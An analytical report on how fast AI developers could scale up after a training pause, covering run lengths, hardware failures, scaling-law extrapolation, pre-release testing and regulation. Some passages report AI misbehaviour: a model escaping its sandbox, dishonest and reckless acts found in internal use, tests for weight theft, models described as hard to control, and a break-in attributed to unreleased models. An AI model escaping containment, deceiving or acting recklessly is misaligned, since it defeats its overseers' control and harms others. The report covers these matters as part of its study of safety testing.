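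A race favours much shorter runs. With 35 times the compute, the developer could finish a model ten times the size of its last one in 26 days, if the sequential steps can be completed that quickly, and have it in use while a rival that chose a longer run was still training. Bergsma and colleagues found that training a smaller model on more data is often the fastest way to reach a given level of performance, because each step takes less time and more data raises the critical batch size.

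The tradeoff between getting a model early and getting a large one is weaker than the formula suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a constant learning rate combined with a running average of the parameters did about as well as schedules that need an end date set in advance. A developer can therefore take a usable model from a run after two months and continue training.

### Recorded run lengths

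Epoch AI lists training times for well over a hundred models. The table shows some of the largest language models of their time.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 days |
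| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 days |

Training runs became about six times longer between GPT-3 and GPT-4. After that they stayed at around three months, although Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 may have taken up to five and a half months. Developers with fewer chips have sometimes trained for even longer. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days and used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute.

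A 2025 Epoch AI analysis of 38 leading language models found that training times had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch also updated the formula for the longest sensible run, which gives a limit of 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2) if algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. If the trend continues, training times will reach that limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

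If the trend toward longer runs had continued, a typical frontier run would now last about seven and a half months. Epoch AI's list has no run published after July 2025, so it doesn't show whether that happened. The three-month runs from GPT-4 to Grok 3 make it doubtful. But Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with no sign yet of the slowdown that a limit on run length should cause.

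That slowdown could greatly affect how a leap after a pause compares with the no-pause trend. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Over a three-year pause, the no-pause trend would rise 46-fold rather than 125-fold, and a developer with 35 times its old compute would nearly be back on it. Epoch AI notes that developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or linking more clusters. Anyone who extrapolates fivefold growth through a long pause assumes that they would.

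### Failures during a run

Chips, memory and network cables fail constantly in large clusters, and in conventional training one failure can stop the whole run. The developer then has to find the faulty part, replace it or work around it, and reload the last saved copy of the model.

Meta's 2022 logbook for its OPT model showed that the company couldn't keep a cluster of 128 servers training for more than a day or two without staff having to step in, as Sevilla and colleagues mention. Two years later, Meta's report on Llama 3 described a much larger cluster that handled interruptions better. During 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

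At a rate of about one interruption for every six years of a single chip's work, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop every 30 minutes and one of 500,000 every six minutes.

The cost depends on how often the developer saves the model. If saving takes time c, the developer saves at intervals of t, failures arrive every m minutes on average and a restart takes r, the share of time lost is roughly

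**c/t + t/2m + r/m**

The three terms are the time spent saving, the work lost since the last save, and the time spent restarting. The loss is smallest when t is the square root of 2cm. Suppose saving takes 30 seconds and restarting takes five minutes. At Llama 3's failure rate, the developer should save about every 14 minutes and would lose 10% of its time, which fits Meta's figure. With 100,000 chips, it would lose about 35%. With 500,000, the next failure would usually come soon after the restart, so the run would make almost no progress.

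So developers can't scale up the methods of 2024 unchanged. They need to save the model in seconds, keep spare servers ready, and keep the rest of the cluster running when one part fails. They have made some progress, since xAI trained Grok 3 in about 90 days at Colossus 1, which had 100,000 chips when it opened. For clusters of a million chips, the best evidence is still Google's simulation of loosely connected groups of chips, which performed well even though each chip failed about six times as often as in Meta's run.

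A developer returning from a pause would probably lose more time than one that knows its cluster well. Its chips would either be new or have spent years serving customers, work in which one broken server interrupts only a few requests. It might not discover faults in the network until all the chips had to work together. A run that takes four months with 10% of the time lost would take a little over five months with 30% lost.

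### Post-training

After pretraining, the base model needs post-training, and developers say little about how long that takes. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Those seven months included a lot of safety testing, so they are an upper limit for GPT-4's post-training. GPT-4 also predates the heavy use of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also limits how short a training run can be, because some of its steps must happen in sequence. A model may need an hour to finish one attempt at a long task, however many chips the developer has, because it writes one token after another. If training needs a thousand updates and each waits for a new round of attempts, it takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Using attempts from versions of the model up to five updates old could cut this to little more than a week. The wait grows again as developers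 train models on tasks that last a day or more.

Large clusters can speed up reinforcement learning by running many attempts at once. McCandlish and colleagues expected complex reinforcement learning to have noisier gradients than ordinary training, and so to benefit from larger batches. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 learned from batches of over a million game moments. Even so, it trained for 296 days, the longest run on Epoch AI's list.

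Some of this work can happen before the base model is ready. During a pause, developers could write tasks and grading software and test both on older models. They could also begin reinforcement learning on an early copy of the new model while pretraining continues, although they would have to repeat at least part of it on the final version. Post-training in about a month seems possible for a well-prepared developer in a race. Two months is a reasonable central guess, and four months allows for long tasks and a few failed attempts.

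### Durations for an estimate

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Pretraining compute, relative to a three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | 0.7 times |
| Central | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months | 1.3 times |
| High | 9 months | 4 months | 13 months | 3 times |

The low figure for pretraining is close to PaLM's 64 days and suits a developer that wants to be first. The central figure adds a month to the usual length of past frontier runs to allow for a larger cluster and a team that is out of practice. The high figure is near Epoch AI's limit and suits a developer that has no close rival, or whose stock of compute is growing so slowly that the developer gains little by waiting.

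These are calendar times, so they include stops for failures. Converting them into FLOP depends on whether the assumed utilisation covers the whole run or only the hours when the cluster was working. If it covers only working hours, the run will be perhaps 10–30% smaller than an estimate based on the full calendar time. If the developer keeps all its chips busy during post-training, those months add to the size of the run as well as to the wait for the finished model.

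## Whether developers can skip intermediate sizes

A developer may come out of a pause with enough compute for a training run a hundred times larger than its last one, but it still has to make that run work. GPT-4, about 70 times the size of GPT-3, came after an intermediate model, GPT-3.5. Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thinks a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if it came a year after one of 10^27. He describes two extreme possibilities and thinks the truth is somewhere in between. In one, capability depends only on training compute, so a developer with enough money can go straight to any size. In the other, money spent on a run far larger than any before it is almost entirely wasted.

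### Predicting a large run from small ones

The best argument for skipping sizes is that small runs predict large ones. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it falls smoothly as training compute grows. Researchers describe the fall with a formula called a scaling law:

**L(C) = aC^b + c**

C is the training compute, b is a negative number that determines how fast the loss falls, and c is the loss that remains however large the run is.

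OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting this curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was accurate. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's score on a set of coding problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but it left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On a separate reasoning task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

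A hundredfold jump in scale looks like a relatively short extrapolation. If the estimate of the exponent b is off by 0.005, the predicted loss above the floor c is off by about 2% after a hundredfold extrapolation and 5% after a ten-thousandfold one. But *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) warns that uncertainty about c adds to the error, and that a change in the data or the optimiser can shift the whole curve.

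Newer tests have had mixed results. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) predicted how models of up to 12 billion parameters would score on a word-prediction test. A curve that ignored c was off by 22% on average, while a better one was off by 6% or 10%, depending on the training data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) predicted the loss of models 2 to 20 times larger than those used for the fit, with a typical error of 8%. An 8% error is large because ten times as much compute lowers the loss by at most 11% if b is −0.05.

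In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters still worked at 268 million, which takes roughly sixty times the compute. At larger scales, laws fitted to different samples of runs gave different predictions because their values of c differed. They also found that loss is a reliable guide to capability only while the training data stay the same. A developer resuming training after a pause of several years would probably have new data.

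All these curves describe runs that work properly. A developer can use them to predict the loss, which helps it notice a fault, but not to predict whether its network and software will keep working in a run of that size.

### Carrying settings up from small models

Developers can typically train a model of the largest size only once (*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, 2026), so they look for good settings on small models and use them for the large one. The best-known method, maximal update parameterisation (μP), adjusts the learning rates and starting values of different layers so that the best settings stay the same as the layers get wider. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes the original demonstration, in which researchers tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large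 model.

A recent test comes close to a hundredfold step. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, describe how the Korean company Kakao trained a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters, of which each token uses 17 billion. They chose the learning rate from five runs of a model a quarter as wide, each on a twentieth of the data. The full run used about 100 times as much compute as each small run, and its loss never jumped. (They give the ratio as 98 to the small runs combined, but their parameter and token counts imply about 20.)

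Kakao's run used only about 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, and other companies had already trained similar models at that size. Kim and colleagues also did not try to predict the best batch size, and they kept the number of layers fixed, which matters because the μP settings in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) carried over to wider image models but not to a much deeper one. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that transferred settings work mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters.

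Good training settings may be easier to find for larger models. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, and 28% did at 134 million. If this trend continues to frontier sizes, choosing the learning rate may be one of the easier parts of a large jump in model size.

### Trouble at new sizes

Another risk is that improvements in small models sometimes disappear or reverse in large ones, according to TIMEWELL, a consultancy that summarised an OpenAI video about GPT-4.5. TIMEWELL says the team therefore started from GPT-4's known configuration and added changes one at a time. OpenAI wanted GPT-4.5 to be a tenfold step up from GPT-4 and began the project about two years before the release. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the video, quotes the team as saying that work started a year before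 the training run. The team did several very large "de-risking runs" in that year.

Most of the trouble during the run came from software and hardware. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes the chief system architect as saying that OpenAI couldn't have used the same software as for GPT-4, because no single cluster was big enough and the run had to span several. The team launched with problems still unsolved, and new hardware failed often in the early months. At one point the estimated time to finish was two years. A rare crash and several seemingly unrelated faults all came from one bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, an explanation that had come last when the engineers voted on the likely cause.

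The team also said that GPT-4.5 was its first model to be limited, in some respects, mainly by data rather than compute. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes at least two training runs of several months each for the project, then code-named Orion. New problems appeared in each run, and the results fell short of researchers' hopes. The finished model took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

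An earlier OpenAI model, Arrakis, seems to have failed because of its design. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had scrapped it by mid-2023 after it proved less efficient than expected. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2025) dates the start of the run to mid-2023, describes it as a test of a design for Orion, and says it was so slow that a larger version would have taken far too long. The dates conflict slightly, but in both accounts a trial run exposed a bad design before OpenAI committed to a larger model.

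Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth more likely failed because of its training recipe than because of its scale. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had put off its release from spring to June and then to "fall or later". Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, says Meta abandoned it because it performed poorly. Behemoth used 288 billion parameters per token and trained on at least 30 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, only 1.4 times as much as Llama 3.1-405B. The design had changed much more. Wolfe, in *Llama 4*, explains that this was Meta's first family of mixture-of-experts models. AI CERTs, a weaker source, blames the failure on the difficulty of routing tokens between experts.

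A developer coming out of a long pause would be tempted to adopt years of new methods and scale up to a far larger run at the same time. Epoch AI suggests that companies with the largest runs tend to keep to proven recipes because they lose more if a gamble fails. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a big run. This is partly why final runs take such a small share of research compute.

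The clearest technical case from 2026 concerns data. According to BestHub's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model*, Elon Musk said that xAI's 0.5-trillion-parameter model had serious faults in the quality, coverage and balance of its training data. Its successor had 1.5 trillion parameters, and the next model had 2 trillion, according to BASENOR's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026). Grok 5, rumoured to have 6 trillion, missed its planned launch at the end of 2025, as R&D World reported. Nobody has publicly given a technical reason for the delay.

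Two better-known delays of 2026 are not evidence that larger runs are technically hard, because neither had to do with scaling problems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

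### What developers can rehearse during a pause

GPT-4.5 needed a year of preparation before training started. Whether a developer has to spend that year after the pause is lifted depends on whether the pause allowed such preparation.

If the limit is set at the size of the largest existing run, developers can spend years testing new methods at that size, and a run 100 times larger would require extrapolating their results by a factor of 100. Under the proposed treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP, an on-trend run of 5 × 10^29 FLOP after three years would be 500,000 times larger than the largest legal experiment. By comparison, GPT-4's loss predictions spanned a factor of about 10,000.

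A limit on total FLOP would also let developers rehearse larger runs. The first 1% of a run 100 times larger than the old record uses only as much compute as that record, so a developer could legally start such a run on its full cluster and stop after a day or two. This would test the network, the software and the model's early behaviour. It would not reveal faults that take weeks to appear, and a regulator might treat it as an attempt to evade the rules. A limit on cluster size would prevent such rehearsals.

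An order to use all compute for customers would rule out even small training runs. Staff would still learn to operate large clusters, and the chips would get past the early period when new hardware fails most often. But serving customers doesn't test the software that keeps a huge training run synchronised, so most of the year's preparation would have to wait. A halt to capability research would delay that preparation in the same way. Skilled staff may also leave during a long pause.

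A company that paused alone could learn from rivals that had kept going, but after a general pause there would be no such rivals. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, though only one of the two Chinese companies they studied clearly fitted that pattern.

### One hundredfold step or two tenfold steps

Suppose a developer has finished preparing and has enough compute to complete a hundredfold run in four months. It can start that run immediately, or it can first spend one month on a tenfold run, using about two-fifths of the chips, and another month studying the results.

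If an attempt takes T months, fails with probability p, and each failure costs F months, the expected time to success is

**T + F × p/(1 − p)**

This example gives compute in multiples of the developer's last run before the pause, and its numbers are illustrative, not measured. It assumes that a failure is discovered halfway through the run. Repairs take two months for the hundredfold run and one month for the tenfold run, so a failure delays the developer by 4 months and 1.5 months respectively. The example also assumes that both tenfold steps are equally hard, and that the chance of completing both without a failure equals the chance of completing the hundredfold run directly without one.

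| Chance that a direct attempt fails | Direct: months | Direct: compute | Two steps: months | Two steps: compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.7 | 121 | 7.1 | 121 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 150 | 8.3 | 133 |
| 70% | 13.3 | 217 | 10.5 | 155 |

Going directly to the large run is faster on average if its chance of failure is below about 53%. The intermediate run uses so little compute that including it reduces the expected total compute once that chance exceeds 30%. It also gives the developer a tenfold larger model after the first month or two, which matters if the large run goes badly.

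A developer in a race might still choose the direct route at a higher risk of failure, because it takes four months if nothing fails, while the two steps take six. But a developer with only 35 times its old compute would need 8.6 months for a hundredfold run, so it would lose more time with each failure. At a 50% chance of failure, the direct route would take this developer about 15 months on average, and the two steps about 14.

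The public record is too thin to give a failure rate. GPT-4 suggests a low one, but Orion's troubled runs suggest a high one, even for a tenfold step. A rate of around 30% seems reasonable for a developer that rehearsed throughout the pause with a familiar recipe, and 70% for one that did not. At those rates, failures and extra steps would add an average of roughly two to seven months to a four-month run. An unprepared developer would also need up to a year of preparation.

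Developers can also overlap the steps. According to BASENOR's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026), Musk said in April 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, the largest with 10 trillion parameters. A developer resuming after the pause could train the tenfold model on part of its cluster while starting the hundredfold one on the rest, and restart the larger run if the smaller one exposes a fault.

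### How much AI systems shorten this stage

AI systems now do much of the engineering at leading developers, so preparation should take less than the year it took for GPT-4.5. They can write test software, examine crashes and search rarely used code, which is how an engineer found the PyTorch bug. Lourie and colleagues used AI assistants to help implement and run some experiments and to derive some formulas. But people still matter, since Rojas reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment projects.

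There is less evidence on whether AI systems can judge a run in progress. OpenAI's team compared judging a run to reading tea leaves, because the signals are noisy and about half the alarming ones turn out to be harmless. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) proposes a test of whether language models can predict how training runs will go, and notes that existing research tasks don't separately measure how well a system decides which experiments to keep.

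The time saved also has a limit, because test runs take weeks however quickly the code is ready. If a year of preparation consists of eight months of engineering and four months of waiting for runs, AI systems that make the engineering three times as fast cut the total to 6.7 months, and no further speedup in engineering can bring it below four months. In the comparison above, halving the time for repairs and analysis brings both routes to about seven months at a 50% chance of failure, so faster engineering barely changes which route a developer should choose.

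## Testing before release and use inside the company

After a large training run succeeds, the developer may spend weeks or months testing the model and building safeguards before releasing it to the public. The developer's staff can start using an early version long before the release.

### The steps between training and release

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. Alignment evaluations test for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or getting around restrictions. Developers also try to break their own safeguards, including the classifiers (smaller AI systems) that screen requests for dangerous content. Outside testers repeat part of this work, and the developer fixes what it can. Developers usually give access to staff first, then to selected customers, and then to everyone.

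Much of the testing can start during training, on saved copies of the model called snapshots. Anthropic automatically checked the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview at regular intervals during training, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its abilities and tests. Trials with human experts can also start early. For the later Claude Mythos 5, biologists and chemists tested whether an earlier snapshot could help with weapons, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. More chips can't speed up such trials much, so starting them early saves a lot of time. However, the final model may behave differently from the snapshot. Anthropic expected the two to have similar dangerous abilities but didn't compare them directly.

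Other tests need the finished model or something very close to it. Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for its automated tests on novel biological weapons, and most of the results in both system cards come from final snapshots. A developer also has to test the classifiers together with the model they will guard.

Fixes can cause further delay. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times after seeing reckless behaviour, and each change gave it a slightly different model to check. Some fixes are quicker. Anthropic dealt with most of Mythos 5's weaknesses in conversations about suicide by rewriting the standing instructions in its chat application.

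Rare behaviour is the hardest to test for. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest acts in fewer than one in 500,000 outputs from early versions of Mythos Preview. Testers need about 1.5 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing something that rare at least once. They can generate those quickly with enough chips, but the worst behaviour came up in long working sessions on networked computers, and Anthropic's automated tests imitated those sessions badly.

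### How long it has taken

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after pretraining ended, and post-training probably took some of that time. *GPT-4*, a collection of data on the model at LifeArchitect.ai, quotes OpenAI's figure of eight months for safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to a small group of partners to help them defend software against attack. It withheld the model from everyone else because of its hacking ability, although the company's own safety policy didn't require that.

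Anthropic had said it hoped to offer that level of capability to all users once it had strong enough safeguards against misuse. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra classifiers. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a shorter staged release. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening the model's safeguards before showing it to outside companies. About 20 companies were in the first preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

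| Model | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of main training, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | 7 months |
| Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Selected partners, 7 April | 6 weeks |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | First internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, 9 June | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview, 26 June 2026 | Reported approval of broad launch, 8 July | 12 days |

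The rows have different starting points, so they don't show that testing shrank from seven months to 12 days. The 15-week figure also spans two models. It measures how long the public waited for roughly the abilities that Anthropic's staff already had, which is what matters for judging the effects of a jump.

### What the rules require

The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI send regulators a report on the model's risks and safeguards around the time of release. The code also calls for lighter evaluations during development.

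California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on a new frontier model by the day they release it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Pillsbury mentions a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

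None of these rules sets a waiting period between the end of training and release. A developer that has done its tests and written its reports can release the model the same day.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), major developers have voluntarily agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, mainly for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. CIO Dive reports that the center's parent agency announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and later took the announcement down.

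President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed in June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using its section on the framework to create mandatory licensing. The administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October that nobody outside could tell which models it covered.

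The government has nevertheless delayed releases. Ten days after the order, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but began with the limited preview at the government's request.

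The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licence requirement, because developers have seen what happens to a company that displeases the administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's aim as voluntary oversight short of licensing. Both can be right, since the first is about how the government has behaved and the second is about what the order says. Each of the two known interventions delayed general access by less than three weeks. A government alarmed by a much larger jump could hold a model back for longer, but an estimator shouldn't assume it will.

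### Use inside the company

The main objection to counting testing as a delay is that the developer's own staff don't have to wait for it. They can use a model as soon as it works, including to write code and run experiments for the next one.

Until Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a snapshot of a new model as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review because it feared that such a capable model might damage Anthropic's systems. During the review, only a small group had access while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They tried to get the model to steal its own weights and replayed a week of real coding requests to see how it would respond. They found no sign of coherent harmful goals, and staff then began using the model.

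The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions, and found that the review had not tested long working sessions hard enough. Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and planned to repeat it. A longer review might have caught more, but some of these problems appeared only when many people used the model for real work, so internal use was part of how Anthropic tested the model before sharing it.

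Because companies use models internally before release, the strongest existing models are often not public. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources said the models were hard or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models inside the company, and others to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that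 the company might slow down or hold back.

The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" doesn't specify the size of the gap in months or FLOP. But there is public evidence of a gap. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. Neither case shows that the unreleased model came from a larger training run, since better post-training could also explain the difference.

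Outside rules can occasionally restrict internal use. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the June export controls covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. That was a side effect of a rule about nationality, and American staff could keep using the models. None of the rules described above makes a developer wait for approval before its staff use a new model.

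### What testing can delay

Testing a model before release delays the effects that depend on outsiders having access to it. Until then, criminals can't use it for hacking unless they steal it, employers can't replace workers with it, and rivals can't study its answers or train their own models on them. Governments and software companies get time to prepare, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. The developer also earns revenue from the new model later, which may slow its next expansion.

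Testing a model before release doesn't delay the growth of training runs, because the largest run is already complete when final testing begins, and the developer can start another while testing continues. It also doesn't delay the use of the model in AI research inside the company, which could speed up later models even if they need no more compute. Someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist. A model that behaves badly can also do damage before release. Mills attributes the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models.

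A long wait before public release could widen the gap between the leading developer and everyone else. If the developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, its researchers spend that time with a tool their competitors lack. Meanwhile, outside researchers and regulators judge the state of AI from older models.

### Whether competition would shorten the wait

After a general pause, several developers might finish new models within weeks of one another, and each would have a reason to release first. The June order's history shows this kind of pressure. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allowed 30 days. OpenAI accepted the limited preview of GPT-5.6 but objected to making such a process the long-term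 default.

Developers can also save time by accepting cruder safeguards. To launch Fable 5 sooner, Anthropic gave it broad classifiers that block some legitimate requests along with dangerous ones, and planned to make them more precise later. A developer in a race could do the same and cut weeks from the schedule without skipping any tests.

On the other hand, a larger jump gives developers more reason to wait. Anthropic introduced the internal review and restricted access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model a bigger step up than most earlier releases. A model trained with 35 or 100 times the compute of the last one could be a much bigger step. Testers could spend the pause writing harder tests and training staff, but they couldn't try those tests on a model of the new size. Some tests would probably be too easy or contain errors, as Anthropic found with its own. In its retrospective,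 Anthropic recommended dry runs on earlier snapshots.

A leading developer might also decide that its best model is more valuable for internal use than as a product. Fable 5 has classifiers that block attempts to copy its abilities or use it to develop rival frontier models, so Anthropic evidently thinks a release can help competitors. Competition is therefore likely to shorten the time to first internal use, but it could either speed up or delay public release.

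### Two dates for an estimate

Any estimate of a jump after a pause should give separate dates for first internal use and public release. The ranges below are judgements based on the few recorded cases.

| | First internal use, counted from the first usable snapshot | Public release, counted from first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Same day | 1 month |
| Central | 1 week | 3½ months |
| High | 1 month | 7 months, or never |

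Same-day internal use was Anthropic's practice before Mythos Preview. The central figure allows for a longer version of Anthropic's 24-hour review, and the high figure allows for a government extending something like the order's 30 days to internal use. For public release, the one-month figure assumes that most testing happens during training, as a developer in a race would want. The central figure matches the 15 weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, and the high figure matches the delay for GPT-4. "Never" applies if a developer keeps its best model to itself and sells only weaker models or finished products.

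Suppose pretraining takes four months and post-training takes two, with a usable snapshot halfway through post-training. Staff would then start using the model a little over five months after the run began, and the public would get it almost nine months in.

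## Gains that need no larger training run

A developer that has just begun a six-month training run can get more out of its existing models in the meantime. It can use training methods that the pause prevented it from using, give an existing base model more reinforcement learning, use more compute on each answer, or have AI systems do AI research. If these gains are large enough, the limits on run size don't limit the jump in capability.

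### Methods held back during the pause

Even with a limit on run size, people can still invent better training methods and try them on small models. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, companies can research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. In July 2026 Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, criticised the scenario in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He argues that anyone who left the agreement could gain a big advantage almost instantly by using all the banned techniques.

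Only some methods work that fast. A more efficient way to run a finished model, or better software tools for it, could help within days. A new post-training method takes weeks or months. A better pretraining design only helps once the developer has trained a new model, which takes about six months in the central estimate above. The AI Futures Project's *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* models this by having a new algorithm raise the value of compute spent from then on, but not of compute spent before.

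The backlog could still be large. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year, so three years of progress is equivalent to a 27-fold increase in compute. If research on small models kept up that pace during the pause and every method also worked at scale, a developer whose first run is 35 times larger than its last would get the equivalent of a 945-fold increase (35 × 27). Without the pause, its runs would have grown 125-fold, and the equivalent increase would have been 3,375-fold (125 × 27). On a logarithmic scale, the first run achieves 74% of the no-pause growth in size alone, and 84% when better methods are included.

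If the pause halved the pace of research, the second figure would drop to 64%. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario lists as an open research question how much a limit on large experiments would slow software progress. Some of the backlog would also fail at scale, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5 when it tried improvements it had tested on small models.

### More reinforcement learning on an old base model

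The best-known early case is o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI compared o1-high, its strongest setting, with GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. The score on graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and on hard competition mathematics from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

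This comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of compute spent per answer, because o1-high also used more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the effect of training more directly. Its score on a 2024 mathematics exam rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps used a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model.

Such gains took little compute partly because developers had done so little of this training before. In 2025 Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reinforcement learning compute that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute would catch up in roughly three and a half to seven months.

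*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that by mid-2025 xAI had used roughly as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. Performance did not seem to improve much, perhaps because reinforcement learning is very inefficient at this scale, though Ord calls the evidence inconclusive.

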